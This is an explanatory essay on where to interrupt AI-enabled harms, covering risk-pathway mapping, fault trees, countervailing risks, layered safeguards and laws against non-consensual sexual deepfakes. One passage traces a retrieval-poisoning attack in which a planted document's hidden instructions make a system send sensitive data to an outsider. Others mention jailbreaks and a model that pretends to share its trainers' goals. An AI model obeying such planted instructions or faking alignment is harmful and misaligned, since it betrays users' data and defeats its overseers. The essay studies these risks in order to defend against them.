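# Choosing where to interrupt an AI harm, and the new risks that interventions create

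## What does it mean to interrupt the mechanism of an AI harm?

A risk mechanism is the chain of causes through which an AI system contributes to a particular harm. An intervention is a rule, technical measure or practice meant to break or weaken one step in that chain. For example, a developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, a government can restrict exports of advanced chips, and an employer can teach staff to recognise fraudulent email. People who study AI governance (how states, companies and other institutions should steer the technology) map these mechanisms to decide where a measure would do the most good. But a measure that breaks one chain of causes can start another, as doctors and environmental regulators have long known.

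A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a model's ability to write malicious code, while harm is damage that people or institutions suffer. A hazard can exist for years before it leads to harm, and it may never do so. In *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation* (2014), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener defines risk as a combination of probability and impact. A measure can therefore lower a risk by making the harmful event less likely or less damaging.

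### The five stages

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to a harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its running example, a cybercriminal uses a general-purpose model to automate spear phishing (writing deceptive emails tailored to particular recipients) in order to get sensitive information from an arms manufacturer's computers.

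During development, a company creates the hazard by building a model that can write fluent, personal messages. At the diffusion stage, the model becomes available to users, including the criminal, who might open an account with the developer or download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download, so its developer cannot control later use). Use begins when the criminal has the model write to the manufacturer's staff. The initial harm occurs if an employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into the files. For the impact, Bernardi and colleagues imagine that the criminal sells the files to a state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

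Bernardi and colleagues define an "initial harm" roughly as an event that would, by default, leave some party worse off or violate a right. The term is slightly odd, since nobody may have suffered anything yet. The break-in counts even if the manufacturer then contains the damage completely.

An intervention sits immediately before the stage it is meant to prevent or shrink. Before development, a company can decline to build a dangerous capability, make its model more likely to refuse harmful requests, or make the model's text easier to recognise as machine-written. All of these would hinder the phisher. Before diffusion, the company can release the model gradually, or keep it on its own servers and offer access only through an online interface, where it can close the accounts of customers who break its terms. Bernardi and colleagues call both groups of measures capability-modifying because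 they change what AI systems can do or who can use them. These measures lie upstream, closer to the production of chips, data and models.

The remaining interventions come later, closer to the use of AI and its victims. They take the existing models and their spread as given and change the society around them. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway.

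Avoidance comes before use. Companies can make the names and contact details of their staff harder to find, and states can threaten phishers with punishment. A court punishes long after the event, but Bernardi and colleagues count the threat as avoidance because it discourages the next criminal. They classify an intervention by the step it acts on, regardless of when someone carries it out. Defence comes between use and initial harm. The manufacturer trains its employees, installs a tool that warns them of suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. Remedy comes after the break-in and before the impact. The manufacturer could have stored false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever buys them. Governments could also make it less attractive for experienced engineers to work for the foreign state, because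 stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

Each later stage of the harm depends on the earlier ones, so the expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the cost of each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang sends 1,000 AI-written messages a month, that one in fifty leads to a break-in, and that each break-in costs the victims $10,000. The expected monthly loss is 1,000 × 1/50 × $10,000, or $200,000. The loss halves if hiding contact details limits the gang to 500 messages, if training cuts the success rate to one in a hundred, or if a recovery plan halves the cost of each break-in. But this holds only if the other factors stay the same. If the gang responds to the training by sending 2,000 messages, the loss returns to $200,000.

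Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and explicitly make no claim about the merits of the adaptive measures they list. Any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which analysts could sort into the five stages in several equally valid ways. The chain also doesn't need a malicious actor. In another of their examples, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient, and the initial harm is that AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with no human able to oversee them. The later *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) draws on similar hypothesised causal chains to decide what to measure when assessing how well a society would cope with shocks from AI. On open-weight models, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that society's preparations must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the technology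 itself.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

In the 1980s, risk analysts were already describing effects like the gang's extra thousand messages. Whipple observed in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that a health or safety rule can reduce a risk or merely move it to another technology or "from one risk bearer to another", though he thought that many and probably most measures caused no conspicuous shift. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) calls the risk that an intervention is meant to reduce the target risk, and any risk that the intervention itself creates or increases a countervailing risk. "Iatrogenic" is the medical word for injury that comes from treatment, and Wiener compares the problem to a drug that relieves one complaint and brings on another.

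Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that interventions designed to improve safety may accidentally increase overall risk, because a system's safety and its intelligence are hard to separate. Work that improves a safety score may also make the system more capable. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) claims that safety measures can shift risk from a model's visible outputs to the less visible behaviour of models in groups.

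*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) sorts countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The book's case studies come mostly from medicine and environmental policy.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk | Offset | Transfer |
| Different type of risk | Substitution | Transformation |

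Hypothetical cases at the arms manufacturer show how the kinds differ. The firm installs an AI tool that flags suspected phishing, and employees begin to click without thinking on whatever the tool leaves unflagged. This is an offset, because the firm loses some of the protection against break-ins that it gained. If the tool also blocks a supplier's genuine email warning that a machine part is defective, and the machine fails, the result is a substitution, because the firm has reduced its risk of espionage but increased its risk of an industrial accident. A transfer occurs if the criminals find the manufacturer too well defended and use the same model against a smaller firm. A transformation occurs if a language model writes decoy design drawings to mislead thieves, a technician at an outside repair shop builds a part from one of them by mistake, and the part bursts and injures someone. The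 decoys were meant to protect people from a stolen weapon design, but they caused a different kind of harm to someone else.

One device can produce more than one kind of risk tradeoff. According to US government figures that Wiener reports, by 1997 driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, an offset of a little over one percent. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, about one death for every five lives saved. To the extent that the people saved were adults, this is a transfer of risk from adults to children.

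The labels depend on how finely an analyst divides types and people. If the manufacturer and the smaller firm count together as "the defence industry", the transfer between them becomes an offset. Usage also varies. Esty's 1996 review of Graham and Wiener's book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, uses "substitution" wherever the effort to reduce one risk creates another. Still, who bears the new risk matters a good deal in practice. Graham and Wiener found, in Esty's summary, that regulators often ignore countervailing risks, especially when these fall on a scattered group or on people outside the regulator's remit. The manufacturer's security officer will eventually see an offset in the firm's own records, but a break-in at another firm will appear in that firm's records.

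Some readers will distrust talk of countervailing risks because of its political history. In the mid-1990s, many American environmentalists saw proposals for more risk analysis as a covert way to deregulate. Esty, who favoured such analysis, agreed that some bills then before Congress would have severely hampered regulators. Wiener thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm. He did not vouch for every example on his own list of countervailing risks, since some claims of this kind were no doubt exaggerated.

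The dispute continues in climate policy. *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, 2026) defends comparing risks when assessing sunlight reflection methods, which are proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Critics fear that such comparisons favour whatever analysts can count and crowd out ethics. Borsuk and colleagues reply that the comparison imposes no single metric and can include dangers as hard to quantify as international conflict. That is a fair defence of the method as they define it, though an analyst under pressure to produce a number may apply it more narrowly. The main lesson for AI is that a countervailing risk somebody has only imagined, like those at the arms manufacturer above, is a hypothesis and needs as much evidence as a claim about the target risk.

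### New risks, costs and failures

Money, delay and lost benefit are costs of an intervention, not countervailing risks. Wiener illustrates the difference with a country whose citizens shower every morning. The time and hot water are costs, because people could have used them for something else. Showering also creates countervailing risks, such as soap in the eye and falls in the tub, which would remain even if the water were free. Lowering a cost can even raise a risk, since a person who showers faster to save time may be more likely to slip.

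Some economists convert a rule's monetary cost into an estimated number of deaths, reasoning that poorer households spend less on their health and die younger. Wiener objects to grouping these deaths with countervailing risks. He argues that a rule can injure people even if it costs nothing, and may injure hardly anyone even if it is very expensive.

With AI, the benefit that people lose is often knowledge. A developer can remove virology knowledge from a model, or filter requests about virology, to deny help to bioterrorists. Bernardi and colleagues point out that this may also hinder students and scientists who want to learn or to fight disease. A student who gets no answer has only lost a benefit. The distinction between a lost benefit and a new risk is less clear when the benefit was itself a protection. Wiener lists a ban on asbestos among his countervailing risks because asbestos was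 the ideal lining for brake pads, and losing it might mean more road deaths. By the same reasoning, if a virology filter delayed a treatment and patients died as a result, the filter would have created a countervailing risk as well as withholding a benefit.

In his 2014 talk Wiener wrote the whole account as a quantity to maximise:

ΔTR − ΔCR + ΔAB − Cost

Here ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk, ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks, and ΔAB is the ancillary benefits, meaning unintended good effects. For example, the manufacturer's rule that a colleague must approve access to sensitive files also hinders a dishonest employee. Wiener (2020) concedes in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that not every side effect is worth including in the sum, because tracing them takes time and delay has downsides too.

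An intervention that merely fails has a ΔTR close to zero. Bernardi and colleagues describe several ways in which safeguards on models fail. Small teams that hold a model's parameters can remove its safeguards cheaply, and users without the parameters can often get around them with carefully written prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did in 2023, when it appeared online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. If the phishing gang writes its messages with a jailbroken model, the manufacturer is just as exposed as it would have been without the safeguard. An intervention creates a countervailing risk only if it leaves someone more exposed than they would have been without it.

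The comparison should count only the harm that an intervention adds. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites get hurt, but Wiener notes that only the risk beyond that of the jobs they would otherwise have held counts against the clean-up. Medical researchers have shown that this kind of distinction is feasible. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Wiener describes, trained reviewers examined more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State to separate injuries caused by treatment from those caused by illness. They attributed an injury to treatment in 3.7% of hospitalisations, and considered only 5% of their judgments about causes to be close calls.

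Those reviewers had a file on each patient. Someone who knows only the manufacturer's yearly losses from phishing has far less information. We would expect flat losses if the training course taught nobody anything, but also if it halved the success rate of the phishing messages while the gang sent twice as many. In the first case the firm needs to replace the course, and in the second it needs to add a measure at another step. It can tell which case it is in only by counting the messages as well as the break-ins.

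## How are the steps that lead to a harm mapped?

Before the manufacturer can count the right events, someone has to list the events that lead from a language model to a stolen file. The five-stage chain of Bernardi and colleagues is too coarse for this, but engineers in other industries have mapped accidents in finer detail for decades. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by tracing the sequences of events that lead to them. It came to prominence in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also use it. At a nuclear plant, for example, analysts work out which sequences of failures could damage the reactor core, so that engineers can put safety measures at the critical points. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks the method for general-purpose AI systems.

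### From a capability to a harm, and back

Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "risk pathway modelling" for tracing the causal steps that lead to a harm, and they build each pathway from six elements. One of their examples is an AI system that looks up documents in a stored collection before answering a question.

The pathway starts from a "source aspect", a capability, body of knowledge or form of access that could set off a chain of harm. In the example, it is the system's ability to add outside documents to its collection. The second element is the hazard this ability creates, which is that somebody could insert a document with false data or hidden instructions. The third is the intermediate steps, the states the risk passes through before it reaches people. The example has one, in which the system processes and stores the document. The fourth is the "propagation operator", the mechanism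 that carries the risk from one state to another and may enlarge it. In the example, a user asks a routine question, the system retrieves the poisoned document, and the hidden instructions trigger an action the user never requested. The fifth is the last hazard before the damage, which here is the system forwarding sensitive data to an outsider. The pathway ends in a "terminal aspect", the area of life in which people suffer the harm, here their privacy and security.

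A map this detailed shows where the harm could be interrupted. The company that runs the system could screen documents before storing them, stop the system from following instructions in them, or require a person's approval before any data leaves the company.

Propagation operators matter most when a harm spreads through institutions. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a medical AI system that makes systematically biased diagnoses. Each wrong diagnosis may be a small harm, but the harms add up as doctors use the system more, and the bias spreads when other healthcare providers adopt similar models. Someone who examined only one diagnosis or one hospital would underestimate the risk.

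Analysts can trace a pathway in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the source. In one of the paper's sketches, a model with advanced reasoning exploits a security flaw, the attack disrupts critical infrastructure, and society suffers. To choose starting points, analysts take each capability or body of knowledge in turn and ask what harms would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed fixed. They consider incompetence as well as competence, because a system can do damage by failing at a task people want done, or by succeeding at a harmful one.

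In backward chaining, analysts start from a harm and work out what it would have required. Mass manipulation of a society, for instance, would require advanced psychological modelling, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Analysts can use each direction to check the other. Working forward can identify harms that have never happened, and working backward from real cases keeps the analysis focused on harms people have suffered and exposes gaps in the forward maps.

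In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws simple maps of six risks, each with a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is a biological design tool, an AI system that helps scientists design biological molecules or organisms. A developer builds and releases the tool. A malicious actor uses it to help design a biological agent, then produces and releases the agent, causing mass injury and death. Chin places some measures upstream, where they reduce what the tool can do, and others downstream, where they make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

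Most of this pathway is older than modern AI. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and purify spores. Chin worries that AI makes such steps easier for people with less skill. The map doesn't show how much easier. Chin assigns no probabilities, and each map follows one of many possible scenarios.

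### Necessary steps and alternative routes

Unlike a row of arrows, a fault tree distinguishes the steps an attacker needs from those the attacker could replace. Wisakanto and colleagues list fault trees among the tools for backward chaining. A fault tree is a diagram with one unwanted event at the top and its causes below, joined by AND and OR gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it happen, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them.

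For the arms manufacturer, the top event is that criminals obtain the sensitive files. An AND gate below it joins three causes: the criminals have a convincing message, an employee falls for it, and that employee's account can open the files. An OR gate sits below the first cause, because the criminals could get the message from a guarded model (one that its developer runs behind safeguards), an open-weight model or a skilled human writer.

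If no employee ever fell for a message, the criminals would fail whatever they had used to write it, because breaking one branch of an AND gate is enough. But a developer that shuts the criminals out of its guarded model closes only one branch of an OR gate, and they can still use the other two. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is sufficient for the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has three, one for each source of the message, and all three include the deceived employee and the account with access. To rule out the top event, interventions must remove at least one cause from every cut set.

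Real interventions usually weaken a step without removing it, so the arithmetic of the gates matters too. For an AND gate, the chances of the causes (each given that the earlier ones have occurred) multiply, like the factors in the monthly losses to the phishing gang. For an OR gate whose independent causes have the chances q₁, q₂ and q₃, the probability of the event is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

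Suppose each of the three sources independently has a 90% chance of yielding a convincing message. The criminals then have a 99.9% chance of getting one, and closing one source completely only lowers this to 99%. Bernardi and colleagues observe that controlling which systems companies build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. On a fault tree, each additional developer of a capable model is another branch under the OR gate.

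The method works best for machines whose parts and failure rates engineers know. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet break a neural network into components in this way, and that an AI system may find routes to failure that the diagram omits. Human attackers can also find such routes. If an analyst leaves out the branch for open-weight models, a filter on the guarded model will seem enough to prevent the harm.

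### Where the probabilities come from

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) quantifies a chain in which every step is necessary. It covers the "build" phase of a biological attack by a non-state group, a phase its threat model treats as a critical bottleneck. A language model writes a protocol, and the overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success. The score weights success by the casualties expected from such a weapon, based on historical data.

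The step probabilities come from a statistical model that compares each step the language model has written with the 20 most similar examples in its reference data. In a long chain, small errors in these estimates compound. Suppose a protocol has ten steps, each with a true success rate of 80%, but the statistical model predicts 90% for each. The predicted chance of completing the protocol is then about 35%, while the true chance is about 11%.

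For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) relies more on expert judgment. It models the risk first without AI and then with attackers using AI, and calls the difference "uplift". It links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it, and draws random samples from the network to get a range of results. The model separates uplift in how effective attacks are from uplift in their volume and targets. This helps defenders because a firm facing more phishing messages needs different measures from a firm facing more effective ones.

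*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how a panel can produce such estimates. The method pairs each parameter of the risk model, such as the chance that a given step succeeds, with an indicator of what AI systems can do. The cyber model uses scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Experts then estimate the parameter's value at several levels of capability. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and may revise them. This process is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. The questions follow a four-step format meant to reduce overconfidence. The same people estimate every parameter in a model, because estimating one often helps with the next. In a second, simulated panel, language models play the experts.

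The nuclear industry also uses expert panels, so the practice has a respectable precedent, but the results are structured opinion about attacks rather than a count of them. Agreement between the human and simulated panels would be weak confirmation, since the language models have probably learned from much of the same literature as the experts. The estimates are more useful for comparing steps within one risk model than for predicting next year's losses.

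### When blocked attackers change tools

An invented example shows how much a comparison of interventions can depend on one missing number. Suppose attackers make 100 AI-assisted attempts a year. They use a guarded model for 80, of which 10% succeed, and a less capable open-weight model for the other 20, of which 6% succeed. That makes 8 successes with the guarded model and 1.2 with the open-weight model, or 9.2 in all.

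The developer of the guarded model now adds a filter that stops 76 of the 80 attempts made with that model, or 95%. If all the blocked attackers give up, the 4 attempts that get through produce 0.4 successes and those on the open-weight model produce 1.2, for a total of 1.6. If the blocked attackers all switch to the open-weight model, their 76 attempts produce another 4.56 successes, and the total is about 6.2. Alternatively, the potential victims could adopt a downstream defence, such as better staff training, that halves every success rate.

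| | Successes with guarded model | Successes with open-weight model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.0 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Filter, blocked attackers give up | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Filter, blocked attackers all switch | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Downstream defence only | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Filter and defence, blocked attackers all switch | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The filter works better than the defence only if fewer than 50 of the 76 blocked attackers switch. The developer cannot tell from its own records how many do, because successful misuse of its model falls by 95% regardless. If all of them switch, total successful misuse falls by only a third.

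Even if everyone switches, the filter prevents about three successes a year, because it moves 76 attempts from guarded models, where 10% succeed, to open-weight models, where 6% do (76 × (10% − 6%) ≈ 3). This benefit depends entirely on the gap between the two success rates, and would disappear if open-weight models also reached 10%. The downstream defence doesn't depend on that gap, because it acts on a step that both routes share. But attackers who fail more often because of it may make more attempts, as the phishing gang did.

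Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, makes a broader criticism of fixed causal maps. He argues that firms and users adapt to a rule and that risks move from visible actors to less visible ones, so regulators should simulate these responses before they act. His data are about students dropping out of engineering degrees, and he extends the lesson to AI by analogy, so we can't use his work to estimate how many blocked attackers would switch. But his advice to test a measure against people's likely responses is sound, and the table above is a very small test of this kind.

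### Safeguards that fail together

If one filter is not enough, more safeguards can be added. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same circumstances. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time and could prevent the harm on its own. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the probability is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

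Most real cases probably lie in between, and even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, including 5% of the time when a common cause disables both, and their other failures are independent. Both then fail about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if they had nothing in common. Adding eight more safeguards with the same weakness lowers this only to 5%. Adding one unrelated safeguard instead, even one that fails 30% of the time, lowers it to 1.6%. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

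Dung and Mai apply the idea to seven techniques for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and check each against seven conditions in which it might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. The second uses ratings from an AI system, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three techniques share almost all their failure conditions. All three depend, for example, on a good answer being easier to recognise than to produce, and a model that pretends to share its trainers' goals could undermine them all.

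Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering more complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty in a model. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They give reasons to expect shared failures but did not measure how often any two techniques fail together.

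The same reasoning applies to misuse. A developer may train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and close suspicious accounts. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model from someone else avoids all three safeguards. Against that attacker, even a mediocre staff training course protects the arms manufacturer more than the three safeguards combined.

### Starting from the harm instead

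Developers and government institutes tend to start these maps from a dangerous capability and then work out how it could lead to harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that they should instead start from the harms they anticipate in a particular setting, and then ask which technical, human and organisational causes together produce them.

The essay's main analogy is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Afterwards, the authorities concentrated on the levee that had failed and built a flood control system that cost $14.5 billion. Yet the deaths also resulted from weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee does not repair. The essay's AI example is harm to chatbot users' mental health. Developers train models not to produce forbidden content, but people use them in ways the developers did not foresee, including very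 long conversations that weaken the effect of safety training.

For sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent, the list of possible measures depends on where the analysis starts. An analyst who began with an image generator would soon think of testing it and filtering its output. The essay starts from the harm to the women depicted, so it also considers those who compile training data, host software, process payments and run search engines. In 2024 some payment companies committed to help limit payments to businesses that trade in such images, and Microsoft promised a pilot scheme to remove duplicates of reported images from Bing's search results. A US law of 2025 requires platforms to take the images down when a victim notifies them. These examples show that more interventions are available, but not that the larger set reduced the abuse further.

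Backward chaining partly addresses this objection because it also starts from the harm. But a backward trace can still end at the model. In their sketch, Wisakanto and colleagues trace mass manipulation to a model's reasoning and its knowledge of human behaviour, and do not mention a weak press or distrust of public bodies. Their method allows for such causes, because an assessor may also treat a society's vulnerability as the bottleneck, but the assessor has to remember to look for them.

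There are still good reasons to start from the model. One model may have many uses, so a measure taken during training or before release can reduce the risk in all of them. In some cases the model's output is itself the harm, as with a fake sexual image, and the essay agrees that developers are well placed to prevent it. It considers model-level measures necessary but insufficient, which is close to Chin's view of upstream measures in general. Capabilities are also the better starting point for harms without precedent. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that waiting for evidence of harm before acting creates a systematic blind spot. The essay covers anticipated harms as well as past ones, but people most easily anticipate harms that resemble ones they have already seen.

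Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score for identifying risks, which includes modelling how they lead to harm, was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their policies tended to focus on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores cover written commitments, so some companies may be searching more widely than their policies require.

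## Which step should be interrupted?

An intervention could usually interrupt a harm at any of several steps. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) offer American lawmakers seven factors for choosing among them. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a law works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it.

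### Seven factors

Lawmakers can prevent a harm or respond to it afterwards. Licences and tests before release are preventive, while incident reports and duties to take content down are responses. Liability does some of each, because a court compensates the victim and the threat of a lawsuit makes other companies more careful. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, such as a death or a manipulated election, and when it arrives too fast for anyone to react. A biased lending system does its damage more slowly, which leaves time to notice and correct it. But lawmakers must predict a harm to prevent it, and because AI has so many uses, they may forbid too much. The choice also affects who pays. Developers bear the cost of preventive rules and typically pass it on to consumers. When the law only responds, victims bear the loss first, and those who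 can't afford a lawyer may never recover it.

An intervention can also weaken attackers or strengthen their targets. Export controls try to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Better ventilation in buildings protects people from an engineered virus, whoever made it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the second approach as armouring the sheep instead of defanging the wolves.

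Measures that restrict capabilities often need a strong central enforcer, so they tend to concentrate power. A few large AI companies are easier to supervise than dozens of small ones, but they may gain enough political influence to weaken that supervision. With many developers, one company may catch a problem that another missed, and a single failure matters less, but competition may lead companies to cut spending on safety.

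Upstream measures are less precise. An export control on chips constrains medical research as much as weapons development, because both use the same chips. A company that offers an AI tool can forbid its use for political advertisements and still allow other political speech, but it then has to monitor how customers use the tool. Upstream measures therefore suit harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the circumstances, such as images of child sexual abuse. Whether a fake video is misinformation or satire depends on who distributes it and how viewers interpret it, so a measure applied close to the viewer is more likely to treat it correctly.

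Curl and Rozenshtein judge whether a rule is enforceable by asking whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the powers, expertise and money to act, and whether the penalty deters. Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. On this evidence, a 50% chance of a $20,000 fine would discourage more people than a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, though both cost an offender $10,000 on average. Enforcement is also harder in a market that is easy to enter, since rules that bind only established firms may shift the activity to less scrupulous ones.

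The "least-cost avoider" factor comes from the law of accidents, where courts and scholars often assign liability to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party can be hard to identify. If a user relies on false medical advice from an AI system, for example, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. For deliberate misuse, the least-cost avoider tends to be the user. For harms that don't depend on context, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties.

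The last factor is whether regulation is the right tool. Governments can also set technical standards, pay for defensive technology, break up dominant firms or buy only products that meet certain requirements. A rule that nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only those who obey it.

### Where the factors conflict

Open-weight models spread power among more companies and users, but they also make it harder to restrict dangerous capabilities and enforce rules. Rules that are easier to enforce are often less precise. Chips are relatively easy to police because a handful of firms design and make the advanced ones, but restricting chips is among the least precise measures available. A rule for users can forbid exactly the harmful act, but it is harder to enforce because there may be millions of users, some of them anonymous or abroad.

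A deepfake in the last days of an election campaign is a hard case because the factors conflict. It spreads quickly and nobody can undo its effect on voters, which favours prevention, but whether it deceives or merely mocks depends on context, which favours waiting. Hawaii and California passed laws against election deepfakes, and federal courts blocked both because their breadth could deter parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein do not weight their seven factors, so two lawmakers who accept them all could still choose different measures.

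### The chain behind a fake sexual image

AI-generated sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are a good test of the factors because governments and companies have intervened at almost every step.

The chain begins when a developer trains an image model on data that includes nude pictures. Someone then offers the model to the public, inside a general chatbot or as a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. App stores, search engines and advertisements bring in users, and payment companies collect their money. A user uploads a photograph, perhaps of a classmate, and gets the fake image within moments. The user may publish it or threaten to, other people copy it, and the victim suffers humiliation, extortion or damage to her career.

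The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), an article by a law firm that represents victims, puts downloads of nudify apps at 483 million by April 2026 and their lifetime revenue at over $122 million. It also cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children depicted in sexual deepfakes in 2025. The download figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, since one user may make hundreds of images and another none.

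The harm happens quickly, and it is nearly impossible to reverse because nobody can recall every copy. For images of adults, it also depends on context, because the picture doesn't show whether the person agreed to it, though consent is irrelevant for images of children.

| Intervention | What it stops | Route it leaves open | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | New models learning from abusive images | Models already released, or retrained by users | Dataset makers and developers |
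| Filters in the model | Abusive requests to that model | Unfiltered apps and open-weight models | Developers, and users with harmless requests |
| Removing nudify apps and their payment services | Easy access for casual users | Websites abroad, models on a home computer | App makers, stores and payment companies |
| Takedown by platforms | Further spread on platforms that comply | Creation, private copies, sites that ignore the law | Platforms, and victims who must report |
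| Criminal penalties | Publication and threats by people who fear arrest | Anonymous and foreign offenders | Police, courts and offenders |
| Help for victims | Part of the later damage | Every earlier step | Charities, governments or the victims |

### Before the image exists

In 2024 several leading AI developers promised the White House that they would keep sexual abuse images out of their datasets and, for certain models, remove all nude images. Removing abusive images protects the people in them, but a model can still learn nudity from lawful photographs and apply it to a stranger's face. Removing all nudity addresses that problem better, though it makes models somewhat less useful to artists and other legitimate users. Dataset makers are well placed to remove the images because cleaning a dataset once covers every model trained on it. The evidence so far consists of promises and doesn't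 show how many fewer abusive images have resulted.

Weak filters had visible effects in early 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to undress others in photographs or put them in swimwear. One picture showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) attributes millions of non-consensual explicit images to Grok, some of them of minors, but doesn't explain how they were counted. X later announced limits on the image tool, and several countries restricted access to X, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*.

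Grok sat inside a social network, so users could make and publish images in the same place. A filter there could have interrupted both steps, and the company running the chatbot could have added it most easily. The episode is good evidence that a popular tool without adequate filters can add a lot of abuse. It is harder to infer how much abuse disappears once the filters are in place, because some users may have moved to nudify apps, which a fault tree would show as another branch under the same OR gate.

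European lawmakers responded by trying to block many routes to the harm at once. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell these systems, put them into service or use them in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The ban also covers general image tools that lack adequate protections. According to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, providers of image and video editors must filter content, detect prohibited material, block requests for it and review reports of abuse.

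On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. One day is too early to judge the ban, but the slow appointment of regulators is more worrying. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not named theirs fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. If the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, a €35 million fine will deter few website owners in a country where nobody is yet responsible for imposing it.

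The European Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudify apps from spreading through their services. App stores are often the main way people reach these apps, according to a Commission statement reported in StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). There are only a few large stores, so a regulator can watch them far more easily than it can watch every app maker.

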